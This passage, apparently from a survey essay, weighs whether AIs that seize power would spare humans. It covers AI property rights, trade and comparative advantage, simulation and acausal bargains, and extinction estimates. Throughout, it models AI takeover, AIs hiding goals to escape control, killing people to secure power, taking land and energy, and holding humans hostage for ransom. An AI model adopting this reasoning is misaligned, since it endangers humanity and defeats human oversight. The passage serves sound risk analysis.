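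Salib and Goldstein expect that, under the right conditions, more capable AIs would gain more from such bargains. Whether they do depends on what the AIs get better at. If the AI's research becomes ten times as valuable and its robots do not improve, the most it will pay humans rises from $10 an hour to $100. If both improve tenfold, the limit stays at $10. If only the robots improve tenfold, it falls to $1.

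The wage also has to cover the energy the person uses. Humanity uses about 2.5 kilowatts per person, or 60 kilowatt-hours a day. If a chip draws one kilowatt, a person who services eight racks a day saves the AI 0.8 kilowatt-hours. An AI with plenty of energy and too few chips might make that trade. Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI short of energy would not. It would have a strong incentive, they write, to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

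They suggest that a powerful AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, and then be short of chips again. Humans would be safest if the AI always had more energy than it could use, but it could use the extra energy to make more chips and would have strong reason to do so.

### Trading with people or taking what they have

More fundamentally, comparative advantage guarantees only that two parties can gain by trading, compared with leaving each other alone. Either might still gain more by taking what the other has.

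Suppose an AI gains $4,000 a year by employing a farmer, but could gain $9,000 a year by covering his fields with solar panels. Both benefit from his job. But if he will not sell and nobody enforces his title, the AI gains more by taking the fields, even if it loses a useful worker. Like the farmer, horses must have had a comparative advantage in something, but their owners still sold them to meatpackers.

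The gain from taking land could be far larger than in that example. The world has about a fifth of a hectare of cropland per person. A solar farm of that size might supply 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run 20 chips around the clock. An AI with idle chips would get 480 chip-hours a day from the land, compared with the 0.8 it saves by employing the person. If it had no idle chips, it would gain nothing from the extra power until it built more.

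In Salib and Goldstein's model, AIs have reason to keep the peace because of comparative advantage, but also because war destroys resources and the AIs might lose. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system, similar to Trammell and Ho's kill switches, that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. People would lose less from this than AIs would, because people do most of their everyday computing on ordinary hardware.

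### Ants

People who doubt that AIs would bother to trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) argues that ants could do many things worth paying for. By her rough estimate, a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of sugar a day and might work for $5. It could probably pick up 70 grams of scraps a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50. A human cleaner costs around $35 an hour. People don't hire ants because they can't explain the job to them, and because ants may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes.

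AIs and humans can talk to each other, so they would not face the communication barrier that stops people from trading with ants. Grace points out that an offer to spare ants if they left the house would benefit both sides. Similarly, even people with no useful skills could agree to move out of an AI's way, which might take the AI less effort than killing them.

An agreement to move would protect people's lives better than their property. An AI would pay someone no more to leave than it would spend on removing them, and that amount would fall as its machines improved. The Cherokees lost their land even though they could understand every offer the United States made them.

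Grace accepts that humans may eventually be less useful to AIs than ants could be to humans. She suspects this might take longer than people expect, because an AI could become very powerful before it became better than humans at every small task.

Soares replies that an AI could use our matter to build a better trading partner. A householder who could make tiny pipe-cleaning robots for less than $5 a day would have no reason to hire ants, even if the ants could communicate well. Once an AI can build a machine that does a person's job on less than 2.5 kilowatts, the person's work is no longer worth the energy needed to support them.

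This reply refutes the idea that being able to talk would keep humans useful forever. It is less convincing for the early years, when hiring an existing person might be cheaper than designing a replacement. It also concerns only usefulness, so it does not apply to an AI that slightly prefers that humans survive.

### Rights that need no human workers

Assadi also wants AIs to own property, but his argument relies on AIs' fear of setting a precedent. Unlike Salib and Goldstein's argument, it does not assume that AIs will want human labour.

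Assadi adds that denying rights to all AIs would give them a common cause against humans. Slave revolts have sometimes led to massacres of free people. In 1804, after such a revolt won Haiti its independence, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there. Britain ended slavery in its Caribbean colonies by law in the 1830s without a comparable massacre, which fits Assadi's view. But the people it freed did not control an army, so their restraint is weak evidence about AIs that control one.

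Salib and Goldstein take the AIs' goals as given, while Assadi thinks legal rights would change which goals companies give them. If a company spends a billion dollars training an AI that is then legally entitled to keep its wages, the company recovers its money only if the AI chooses to repay it. Companies would therefore have a commercial motive to solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AIs want what their makers intend.

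This motive may be weaker than it looks. The company only needs the AI to repay its debts, which an AI could do without caring whether humans live. Even an AI that planned to revolt later would repay them, since refusing would reveal its disloyalty. Companies already have a reason to make AIs do what customers ask, so it is unclear how much the change would add. Investors might also decide not to pay for training, which would slow AI development and could therefore help humans.

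### Barnett's case for AI freedoms

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Assadi's employer, Mechanize, argues that humans should consider giving AIs legal freedoms. He focuses on a period when AIs can plan and work independently but are too weak to take over. If their owners can shut them down or change them at any time, AIs whose goals differ from their owners' have a reason to hide those goals and try to escape.

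An AI that wants paperclips and is about as capable as a human could steal them, but humans may then switch it off. If it can own property, it can take a job and buy paperclips openly, which is safer for it and probably yields more of them. Barnett thinks letting AIs own property would cost humans little if developers made AIs loyal, because loyal AIs could give their wages away. He also favours keeping some controls on AIs.

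The main objection is that an AI would still want whatever the law forbade. Suppose an AI could double its wealth by secretly releasing a virus that killed its human business partners, with a 40% chance of being caught and losing everything. If it valued every dollar equally, it would go ahead, because on average it would end up with 1.2 times its present wealth. The law would deter it only if the chance of being caught were above 50%. If AIs ran the police and the courts, they would need their own reasons to catch it.

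Barnett answers that cooperation among humans also rests largely on rules that people adopted because they worked. Cheating usually fails, and where it succeeds, societies change the rules. But human societies also benefit from the many people who obey rules without calculating whether they gain by it. Even a ruthless corporation has employees who may refuse an order or report a crime. A legal system would be much more fragile if every judge and police officer obeyed the law only when it served their own interests.

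Barnett thinks that in the longer term humans would become easier to kill but also less of an obstacle, much as hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that AIs would kill humans to stop them from interfering. But it does not address the fear that AIs would want humans' land, and most hunter-gatherers lost their land because other people wanted it.

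In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett accepts that humanity's influence relative to AIs could become very small, but argues that individual people could still thrive, as aristocrats did when they adapted to a changing world. Many British aristocrats kept their estates as they lost power, but Russia's landlords lost theirs.

### Owning nearly everything lawfully

Giving AIs property rights would probably speed up the lawful shift of wealth that Millidge describes. In Bostrom's scenario, humans receive nearly all income because they own the machines. If AIs owned themselves, they would keep their wages, and humans would receive only the income from other capital.

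Suppose the AIs' work earns 70% of world income and other capital earns 30%, roughly how labour and capital divided income in the past. Humans own all the other capital at the start, and everyone saves the same fraction of their income. Human wealth then grows in proportion to total capital raised to the power 0.3. When total capital has grown a hundredfold, humans have four times their original wealth but own only 4% of the total.

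Each AI would earn less if AIs could copy themselves freely. Copies would compete for work until wages fell to the cost of running them, and much of the income would go to the owners of the chips, who would be humans at first. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right to copy freely because a huge population of cooperating copies could overwhelm humans. Limiting copies would also make each AI richer.

Salib and Goldstein also oppose giving AIs the right to improve themselves or to keep their activities private. They would make the other rights conditional on AIs not using their wealth to become more dangerous, for example by buying weapons or political influence. AIs with property would have something to lose if they broke these rules, but penalties would deter them only while someone could impose them.

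### How long the protection would last

Salib and Goldstein limit their claim to AIs of moderate power, which might defeat humans but would risk heavy losses if they tried. Humans can control weaker AIs without giving them rights. Salib and Goldstein write "We are dead either way" about the strongest AIs, which could win with almost no losses and have no use for human work. They think the range of moderate power could be very wide.

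A moderately powerful AI might use its property to become one of the most powerful. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights it would almost certainly attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. That follows if humans and AIs really are in a prisoner's dilemma. But if humans could have kept the AI under control without giving it rights, those rights might allow it to win.

How long peace lasts also depends on how quickly human work loses its value. Suppose a successful seizure is worth as much to the AIs as two years of trade at its starting value, and that they value future gains as much as present ones. The table shows how long they would still gain more by continuing to trade than by seizing human resources.

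| Human work loses half its value every | Total gains from future trade, in years at the starting value | How long trade beats seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | Not at all |
| 2 years | 2.9 | About 1 year |
| 5 years | 7.2 | About 9 years |
| 10 years | 14.4 | About 29 years |

These periods would be shorter if seizure became easier as the AIs grew stronger, and longer if humans came to own less worth seizing. In every case, trade stops protecting humans while their work still has some value, because the AIs expect to gain little from future trade.

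Some human work might lose its value slowly. Salib and Goldstein mention tasks that need sensitive hands and tasks for which training data is hard to get. They also speculate that AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain jobs. Governments could forbid AIs from getting better at particular tasks, but humans who could enforce that ban could probably enforce their property rights too.

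Once machines did all the useful work, an AI that had kept the peace only for human labour would have no reason to continue. Legal rights granted to AIs earlier could still help if they had led to many different AIs owning property under the same law as humans. Those AIs might protect human owners for the reasons Assadi gives.

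## Could other powerful agents give an AI a reason to spare humans?

Even if humans had nothing to offer a superintelligence, it might spare them if another agent gave it something in return. A superintelligence that had defeated everyone on Earth might expect to deal with powerful agents elsewhere, and some of them might care about humans. Keeping Earth habitable would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, so even a small offer could be enough.

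Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lists four ways other powerful agents could give an AI a reason to spare humans. Aliens might buy humans from the AI. Someone might be running the AI in a simulation and might reward it for sparing humans. Civilisations that never meet the AI might bargain with it by predicting what it will do. Or the AI might treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose elsewhere.

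### Selling humans to aliens

An AI that spread through space might meet aliens who would give it energy or matter in return for humans. Soares thinks this is plausible, but he expects the AI to sell brain scans rather than living people. It could scan people's brains, kill them, and keep the scans in case a buyer appeared. Kind aliens might buy the scans, run them as uploads, and give them somewhere to live.

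The AI would probably wait a long time to meet alien buyers. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Matolcsi (2024) argues that the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, some would already have conquered Earth. At 100 million light years, they and the AI would meet in about 50 million years if both set out today at almost the speed of light. Storing scans of humans for that long would take far fewer resources than supporting a living population. The prospect of a sale therefore gives the AI little reason to leave anyone's home or farm alone, unless it expects aliens to pay much more for people who have never died.

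The buyers might not be kind either. Soares suggests some might want humans altered to suit their tastes. Greenblatt doubts such buyers would outbid kinder ones, and points out that an AI can copy an upload for free, so one sale doesn't rule out another. But that also means the AI could sell copies of the same person to both kind and cruel buyers.

### A victory that might not be real

Matolcsi's own proposal relies on simulations. He traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Bostrom discusses a version called "anthropic capture" in *Superintelligence*. Matolcsi was answering Soares's post *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, which argues against several weaker versions.

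He imagines that humanity solves the alignment problem, gains control of much of the universe, and simulates many societies that are about to build a superintelligence. The simulations are detailed enough that an AI that has just taken over cannot tell it is in one. Such an AI can earn ten real planets. To do so, it must prevent anyone from building dangerous rivals, and alter itself so that it will never harm humans and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes capable enough to find out whether its world is real. The simulators then reveal themselves and give it the planets. If it harms people instead, the simulators stop it, and the most it can expect is a computer to run on.

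An AI that had really won would face the same choice without knowing that its victory was real. Let *p* be the probability it gives to being in such a simulation. Let *c* be what it would lose by sparing humans in reality and *r* the reward in the simulation, both as shares of the resources it would control if its victory were real. It expects to gain by sparing humans if

*pr* > (1 − *p*)*c*.

If *c* is a billionth and *r* is a millionth, the expected reward just exceeds the expected loss when *p* is one in a thousand. When *p* is 1%, the expected reward is about ten times the expected loss. The AI might later become certain that its world was real, but by then it would already have bound itself to leave humans alone.

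The probability that the AI is in a simulation could be high if successful civilisations ran many simulations. Suppose half of all civilisations lose control of their AI, and each of the others runs two simulations of such a takeover. Simulated takeovers then outnumber real ones two to one, so an AI that appears to have taken over should put the probability that it is in a simulation at two thirds.

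Soares doubts that anyone could keep an AI unsure whether it is in a simulation. A simulation run by present-day humans would contain far less computing power than the real world, and an AI might test whether its world is real by seeing how a stock market responded to its trades. Matolcsi answers that a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies could do much better, if necessary by letting life evolve on a real planet under fake stars.

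Soares also asks why simulators would reward an AI for mercy rather than for, say, filling the universe with corkscrews. Matolcsi replies that the people most likely to simulate present-day Earth are its own descendants, many of whom would care about humans. Lucius Bushnaq objects that an AI that had won could also run simulations and reward the AIs in them for ignoring humans. If humans rarely won, it might have many more resources for this than they would. Matolcsi thinks the rewards would use most of the resources, and that humans would give up more to save Earth than an AI would to have it destroyed.

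### Bargains between worlds that never meet

Soares's more basic objection is that the number of simulations shouldn't matter to an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in total. He relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Suppose humans keep control in one branch in a billion and run a trillion simulations there. Simulated AIs would outnumber real ones by about a thousand to one. But the humans giving the rewards would still control only a billionth of all resources, so they could offer no more paperclips than if they had run a single simulation.

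Whether such an AI spares humans depends on how much others can offer it. Humans who had solved alignment in other branches could make an offer through acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by each predicting what the other would do. These humans would work out what kinds of AI had taken over elsewhere and how each would treat its humans. If a paperclip-making AI would spare people, they would make paperclips for it in their own branch. The AI would work out that they were doing this and spare people to get the extra paperclips.

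Soares stresses that this works only if what the AI receives depends on what it does. People might release an AI because they guess there is a 50% chance that it will later give them half the universe. But they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, so an honest one gains nothing by giving them half. People today could not make such a bargain, but a civilisation with its own superintelligence might predict the AI's behaviour well enough to do so.

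The table assumes that sparing humans takes a billionth of an AI's resources, that every branch contains equal resources, and that the AI cares about the total across branches.

| Branches where humans win, compared with those where they lose | Share of their resources the winners must pay |
|---|---|
| Equally common | One billionth |
| A hundredth as common | One ten-millionth |
| A millionth as common | One thousandth |
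| A billionth as common | Everything |
| A ten-billionth as common | Ten times everything, so no deal is possible |

The winners would also need to know what the AIs wanted. Soares points out that one might make paperclips and another giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi suggests that winners could choose at random which kind of AI to compensate, with each kind's chance proportional to how common it was. If a million kinds were equally common, each would take over in a millionth of the losing branches and be compensated in a millionth of the winning ones, so the ratios in the table would stay the same.

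Soares at first thought that winners would waste most of their payments on AIs that had never existed. He withdrew this objection after a private discussion with Matolcsi, and now accepts that winners could avoid the problem by waiting until a real species within their reach was about to launch a hostile AI, then using that AI as their sample. But he thinks the whole scheme then amounts to a sale to aliens, and that people who hope for such a sale should expect a strange and not necessarily pleasant future.

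### Are the winners too rare?

Soares argues that humanity's success at solving alignment may depend on facts about computer science and human competence that hardly vary between the branches that start from today. A 20% chance of success therefore doesn't imply that humans will succeed in 20% of those branches. Similarly, if a coin has already landed, a person who hasn't looked may give heads a 50% chance, but every later branch contains the same result.

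To show how bad this could be, he supposes that a losing civilisation could have won only if 75 fifty-fifty quantum events had all gone its way. Winners would then be about 40 billion trillion times rarer than losers. Even if the winners traded away everything they had, they would struggle to secure a single star for each losing civilisation.

Matolcsi and Greenblatt think chance has more influence than this. Greenblatt argues that a single quantum event 35 years ago could have determined whether someone as useful as Soares was born. If one such person lowers the risk of an AI takeover by one in ten billion, humans must win in vastly more branches than Soares's example suggests. But this is only a minimum for how often humans win, and the table shows that if they won that rarely, they still couldn't offer enough.

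Soares agrees that chance could make a large difference over 50 years, since it would change which people were born. But he thinks humans in branches that separated earlier would have many more lost populations to rescue and less reason to care about any particular one.

Help could also come from other species. Greenblatt suggests, as a conservative guess, that evolved life controls about 1% of all resources and would devote a millionth of that share to saving others from AIs. That is one hundred-millionth of all resources, ten times the amount assumed necessary to spare humans. Soares doubts that other species would devote so much to strangers.

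Greenblatt also proposes a kind of insurance. Suppose three planets each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their AI. Their inhabitants could agree that any species that keeps control will give resources to the AIs on the other planets in exchange for sparing the people there. Everyone is then safe unless all three species lose control, so the chance of extermination falls from 50% to 12.5%. The species don't need a formal agreement if each can predict that the others would do their part. But if the same fact about computer science decides the outcome everywhere, all three keep or lose control together, and the insurance doesn't help.

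Soares compares humanity to a lifelong smoker with a visible tumour who wants to join a cancer insurance scheme, because more competent civilisations could work out that they were safer and refuse to share the risk. Greenblatt replies that the members need only be as competent as humanity appears to be now. Even if alignment turned out to be very hard, he would expect more than one in a thousand such civilisations to keep control of their AIs. If exactly one in a thousand did, those civilisations could use about a millionth of their resources to compensate AIs elsewhere for sparing their makers. His argument is convincing if his estimate of how many keep control is roughly right, but that estimate is a guess about civilisations nobody has observed.

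### Who would pay, and for what?

Winners might prefer to spend their resources on something else. Soares thinks one large universe may be more than twice as good as two small ones, because people enjoy themselves more together. Winners could also create happy people at home with fewer resources, or simulate the people who had died, without paying an AI. Those who regarded a copy as the same person might well choose the simulation.

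Christiano expects that enough of them would contribute, because humans would give up much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. Greenblatt finds it plausible that almost everyone would have better uses for their resources, but thinks contributions from a tiny fraction could be enough. Matolcsi calculates that if the eight billion people alive today each received an equal share of the universe, and winning and losing branches were equally common, 80 people could provide a hundred-millionth of a universe by giving up their shares. Eight could provide a billionth, though it would take 800 if winning branches were a hundredth as common.

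People who felt strongly about this while their families were in danger might feel differently once they were safe, so Matolcsi wants to make a promise to himself. Wei Dai replied that this is like a child vowing to spend all his future wealth on comic books and action figures, and doubted that anything done today could bind people after a superintelligence arrives. This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on promises, but the AI needs only a reasonable chance of being rewarded. If the reward is a thousand times what the AI gives up, and the AI is equally likely to be the real victor or a simulated one, a promise with a 1% chance of being kept is still worth ten times what the AI gives up.

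Agents that reward an AI for sparing humans might also end up preserving a life that nobody would want. Soares imagines people living in a computer that grants every wish immediately, which soon drives most of them mad. He thinks it would be very hard to specify what humans really want in terms an alien mind would follow correctly. Matolcsi asks for much less, mainly that the AI leave people alone, and argues that it could predict what simulators would reward much as it learned to predict what its trainers would reward.

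He proposes giving the AI ten planets if it leaves people free on Earth, fewer in proportion to how many it kills while taking over, and two if it kills everyone but runs them as uploads. He would give another ten for improvements that people on Earth did not object to. An AI that accepted the highest offer might leave farms and houses with their owners, but if it settled for two planets it could take everything. The offer would do little to prevent deaths during the takeover. If the AI thought simulation and reality equally likely, it would give up a reward worth a millionth as much as winning for anything that raised its chance of winning by more than one in a million.

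### When a choice is evidence

Evidential cooperation works without a deal with any particular partner, but it depends on how an agent thinks about its own choices. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best prospects if everything outside the agent's control stays fixed, while evidential decision theory recommends the act with the best prospects given that the agent performs it (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024, *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*).

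Suppose two copies of an AI are in separate rooms, and each can either take one unit of energy for itself or give three to the other. A causal reasoner takes one, because its choice cannot affect its copy's choice. An evidential reasoner expects its copy to make the same choice it does, so it gives three and expects to receive three.

The same reasoning could apply more weakly to agents that are only somewhat alike. Suppose a million civilisations exist elsewhere, and an AI's decision to spare humans makes it 0.1 percentage points more confident that each of them will help with its aims. The expected number of helpers then rises by a thousand. If each helper devotes more than a trillionth of what the AI owns to the AI's aims, the AI expects to gain more than the billionth of its resources that it gives up by sparing humans.

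The helpers have to be both similar to the AI and pleased that it spared humans, which is a difficult combination. Other AIs may reason most like it but have no interest in humans, while evolved species may care about beings like humans but make decisions quite differently. Matolcsi suggests that humans' willingness to rescue others is evidence that luckier civilisations would rescue humans. Soares compares this argument to a child claiming part of the credit for a firefighter's rescue because the child was willing to do the same. Matolcsi replies that the comparison fails if the rescuers are people much like us in another branch, because their decisions would be closely related to ours.

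Christiano thinks evidential cooperation alone might make an AI care a tiny amount about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilisation. Soares says the idea has seemed like nonsense whenever he has looked at it closely. Neither gave a detailed argument, so their exchange provides little support for a confident view either way.

### Would the AI reason this way?

Each of the four possibilities requires the AI to accept something different.

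| Possible reason to spare humans | What the AI must accept |
|---|---|
| Sale to aliens | Buyers probably exist, and their payment is worth waiting for |
| Reward in a simulation | Its victory may not be real |
| Acausal trade | It can gain from agents that predict its choice but that it can never affect |
| Evidential cooperation | Its choice is evidence of what similar agents do |

An AI that considers only what its actions cause would ignore offers from other branches, but it could still sell humans to aliens or try to earn a simulator's reward. Matolcsi wants to run actual simulations partly to influence such AIs. But an AI that behaved well only because it believed it had many simulated copies would be easy to exploit. Greenblatt expects other agents to use similar simulations to take everything it had. Humans would then have to bargain with those agents.

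Philosophers disagree about whether an ideal reasoner would accept acausal trade. Yudkowsky and Soares developed functional decision theory, which judges a way of choosing partly by how others respond when they predict it. *On Functional Decision Theory* criticises the theory with a puzzle about two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million only if a predictor expects the player to take that box alone. The essay argues that taking both is rational because it always gives the player $1,000 more, even though almost everyone who takes just one leaves with a million.

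Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, training may not produce an AI that agrees with them. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that a theory can recommend the best choices by its own standard without helping the agents that follow it get more resources. Competition might then favour AIs that never give up resources for benefits they cannot observe. An AI could also be very good at politics and deception but dismiss the whole subject, as many successful people would.

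Another problem is that the AI would have to give up the most to spare humans during the takeover and soon afterwards, when Greenblatt thinks it might not yet be able to predict distant agents well. Once it became more capable, it might conclude that it should have spared everyone.

In *Message to Any Future AI*, Turchin (2021) writes directly to the AI, giving reasons why exterminating humanity is not in its interest. Matolcsi hopes that an AI will find his post and treat it as evidence that some humans would reward an AI for sparing humanity. Such texts could make the idea easier for an AI to notice, but they can't show that anyone elsewhere has the resources to give such a reward.

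### Threats

An AI that knew distant civilisations would compensate it for protecting humans could demand more by threatening to torture the humans. The more those civilisations were willing to give, the more valuable human hostages would become. Greenblatt thinks AIs are unlikely to be actively motivated to kill or mistreat humans, but he mentions such threats as one possible reason they might be, and expects that the results would probably be worse than death.

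Simulators could also threaten AIs, for instance with suffering if they killed anyone. Matolcsi rejects this as immoral, and wants every simulated AI to end up glad that it existed, even if it refused the offer. Soares thinks a sensible AI would ignore such threats, since an agent known to give in invites more of them. Refusing to give in might also protect humans, if civilisations that cared about them refused to pay ransom and AIs could predict this. But it would be hard to tell a payment for sparing humans from a ransom if the AI being paid had put them in danger.

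One commenter advised Matolcsi not to commit to the scheme, because nobody yet knows how to handle this kind of blackmail, and to promise only to think carefully about the scheme after a superintelligence arrives. Matolcsi accepted much of this advice. He still intends to contribute if humans win, unless a serious new objection appears.

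## How likely is extermination if AIs take over?

The probability that an AI takeover exterminates humanity is the probability that AIs take over multiplied by the probability that everyone dies if they do. People who agree about one often disagree about the other. In 2023 Christiano put the probability of a takeover at 22% and the probability that most humans die because of one at 11%, which implies about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. One commenter on Yudkowsky's arguments is 95% sure that AIs would take over if anyone built a superintelligence soon, but sees only a 10–30% chance that everyone would then die.

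No AI has ever taken over, so all the published probabilities are judgements rather than measurements of how often people survive. Christiano asks readers to treat his estimates as having half a significant figure, and says he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt breaks his estimate into parts, assuming that a takeover has already happened. He defines extinction as every human dying within 300 years as a result of the takeover. Rewiring someone's brain without consent, so that they become a very different person, counts as killing them. If a population made an informed choice to die out, that would not count as extinction.

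He begins with industrial expansion:

1. There is perhaps an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, either because they care or because other agents would reward them.
2. There is about a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for example because the AIs are impatient or racing each other. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly 70%.
3. There is perhaps a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources. This lowers the 20% to about 15%, and raises the result to 72%.
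4. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly at all, which raises it slightly further, to about 75%.

That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

Greenblatt adds a 4% chance of extinction because AIs actively want to kill people or do something equally bad to them. Humans feature so heavily in training that an AI might develop strange preferences about them. He thinks this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its values would probably care about something less specific than the people who happen to be alive. He also gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself causes extinction if expansion doesn't.

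These three figures add up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. Adding them overstates the total a little, because more than one of the causes could occur in the same case. Treating the three causes as independent gives about 22%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects an average of 35% of people to die, which adds about 26 percentage points and brings the average death toll across all cases to about half of humanity. That average combines outcomes in which everyone dies with others in which hardly anyone does, so it is not a forecast that half of humanity will die.

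He doesn't show how he reached 35%, but his other figures roughly support it. Averaged over all outcomes, expansion that stops short of extinction kills about 14% of people, and a takeover that stops short of extinction kills about 20%. These add up to about 34% in the cases where humanity survives, not counting deaths from active motives.

### If the 85% is too high

The first step, whether AIs would care even a little, matters most. A commenter on the notes accepts much of Greenblatt's reasoning but puts the chance of this at no more than 10–15%. As reasons an AI might care, he gives about 1% to its own preferences, 1% to trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5–10% to dealings with aliens.

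He doubts that an AI that took over would care about humans. For an AI to care about actual humans, and keep caring as it became superintelligent, its training would have to go very well, and he thinks an AI trained that well would not take over. So if an AI does take over, its training has probably failed badly. This is a good reason to be less hopeful about AIs that take over than about AIs in general. But training could fail to make an AI obedient and still leave it caring slightly about people. Greenblatt thinks this is reasonably likely even if developers do no more about alignment than is commercially convenient.

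The effect on the total depends on what happens when AIs have no motive to spare anyone. Greenblatt says that everyone would then die, which fits his 15% for extinction from expansion. If *s* is the chance of at least a slight motive, and his other figures stay the same, the chance of extinction is

1 − *s* × 0.96 × 0.95.

| Chance of at least a slight motive | Chance of extinction | Average share of people who die |
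|---|---|---|
| 85% (Greenblatt's original figure) | 22% | 50% |
| 35% (his later figure for the AI's own preferences) | 68% | 79% |
| 15% (the commenter's upper figure) | 86% | 91% |
| 10% (the commenter's lower figure) | 91% | 94% |

A less pessimistic assumption is that three fifths of the disasters caused by expansion kill everyone, whatever the AI's motives, since that is the ratio of Greenblatt's 15% to his 25%. With the other two causes included, the commenter's figures give a 55% to 60% chance of extinction. Under either assumption, replacing this one number at least doubles Greenblatt's estimate.

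The second row shows how much of Greenblatt's optimism depends on other agents. In a later comment under the Redwood Research notes, he gave a 35% chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He gave a 75% chance that trade would provide enough reason, assuming the AIs care about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If that assumption held and the two reasons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, almost exactly his original figure. But Greenblatt agrees that they are connected. If humans turned out not to care about rescuing strangers, that would be evidence against both kind AIs and generous rescuers elsewhere. Someone who dismisses trade with distant agents should be much more pessimistic than he is.

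He has become somewhat more pessimistic. In the same comment, he estimated about a 35% chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity and about a 25% chance of something effectively like extinction.

### Killing to win or keep power

An AI might kill people because it expects them to fight back, even if sparing them would take few resources. Weaker AIs may be more likely to do this than stronger ones, because killing would improve their chances more. Suppose a fairly weak AI has a 60% chance of taking over without mass killing and an 80% chance with it. It would hold back only if it valued human survival at more than a fifth of what it hoped to win. A far stronger AI might improve its chances by only one in a trillion, so it would hold back even if it valued human survival at a billionth of what it hoped to win.

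Christiano similarly thinks that even a moderately advanced machine civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the risk of serious trouble from humans to well under one in a billion. A weak AI might not be able to do this. It might also threaten mass killing to make governments back down, and then have to carry out the threat.

One of Greenblatt's critics thinks the most plausible route to extinction is through an AI only slightly more capable than humanity, which would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs. Once it had enough robots to manage without human workers, the critic argues, killing nearly everyone would make the rest of its plan much simpler.

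Greenblatt replies that mass killing could also provoke a stronger response, while an AI that waits can build up power gradually. In his example, the "race" ending of AI 2027, killing many people early would have put the AIs' plans at risk, and by the time the AIs did kill them, they were almost certain to keep power anyway. An AI might also need human allies for a while. Even if killing 30% of people improved its chances, killing 90% might not improve them much further.

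He finds coups somewhat reassuring because they usually kill a small fraction of a country's people. Critics answer that coup leaders want a population to rule, whereas an AI would not need one. Greenblatt points out that rulers who live on mineral wealth need few of their citizens either, and still rarely kill most of them. But such rulers need foreign customers, who might impose sanctions after a massacre. An AI with its own mines and factories would not depend on customers, so coups are only weak evidence that it would spare people.

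If AIs already run the police and the armies with human consent, they may have little more power to gain by killing people. The danger is greater if they hold most but not all of the power, because removing the remaining human opposition could make them noticeably safer. Greenblatt also counts deaths from failed takeover attempts. An AI with little chance of ruling the world could still kill millions of people while trying.

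### War between AIs

Christiano thinks war between powerful AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover, more likely than an entirely indifferent AI killing people for their resources. Even if two warring AIs both preferred to keep humans alive, each might seize farms and power stations to supply its forces, or keep building factories after the air became too hot for people. They would also have reason to bomb each other's power grids and ports, which humans would need for food and water.

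Fear of a rival could lead an AI to attack sooner. Suppose it has a 60% chance of winning if it attacks now. If it waits a year, it has a 90% chance if no rival moves first and no chance if one does. It does better to attack now if it thinks the chance of a rival moving first is above one third. It would then be fighting while it was weaker and had more to gain from killing people. This could happen even if every AI obeyed a human, because the humans might fear one another too.

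A commenter under Greenblatt's notes worries that an AI in a hurry might provoke a nuclear war between human governments. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, and sees no strong argument that the resulting nuclear winter would kill far more. But some published climate models imply that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill billions. AIs that wanted people to survive could reduce the famine, but AIs at war might have other uses for the energy this would take.

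### Few deaths or almost everyone

The writer John Clark Levin thinks Greenblatt gives too much weight to outcomes in which billions die and billions survive. Levin expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, mainly because humans would fight back desperately if they saw the oceans about to boil. In his view, they might defeat the AI before its advantage became decisive, but otherwise it would exterminate them to end the threat.

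He adds that societies tend to hold out until their defences fail, and then collapse quickly. Hospitals keep pandemic deaths low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until the enemy defeats it. He also compares a takeover to an airliner accident. Most accidents kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers and spares the rest. Similarly, an AI would need an unusual combination of strength and motives to kill only about half of humanity.

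Levin gives a 29% chance that superintelligence kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. He concludes that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. This follows if half the people die on average in the middle group and every takeover kills more than 1% of humanity, since (29 + 4) / 37 is 89%. The high figure therefore depends partly on leaving out takeovers that kill almost nobody. If these made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, the average would fall to 70%.

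The argument about resistance also depends on humans still having weapons. Levin recognises that people could die passively if they lost all power almost at once. But they could also lose it slowly, by handing their armies to AIs over several decades. They would then be unable to fight when the oceans began to warm, so the AIs would not need to exterminate them to protect themselves.

The comparison with airliners is even weaker. A crash subjects everyone on board to roughly the same forces, but people live all over the world, and an AI that built shelters could decide how many to build. Human conquests have often killed a large part of a population and left the rest alive.

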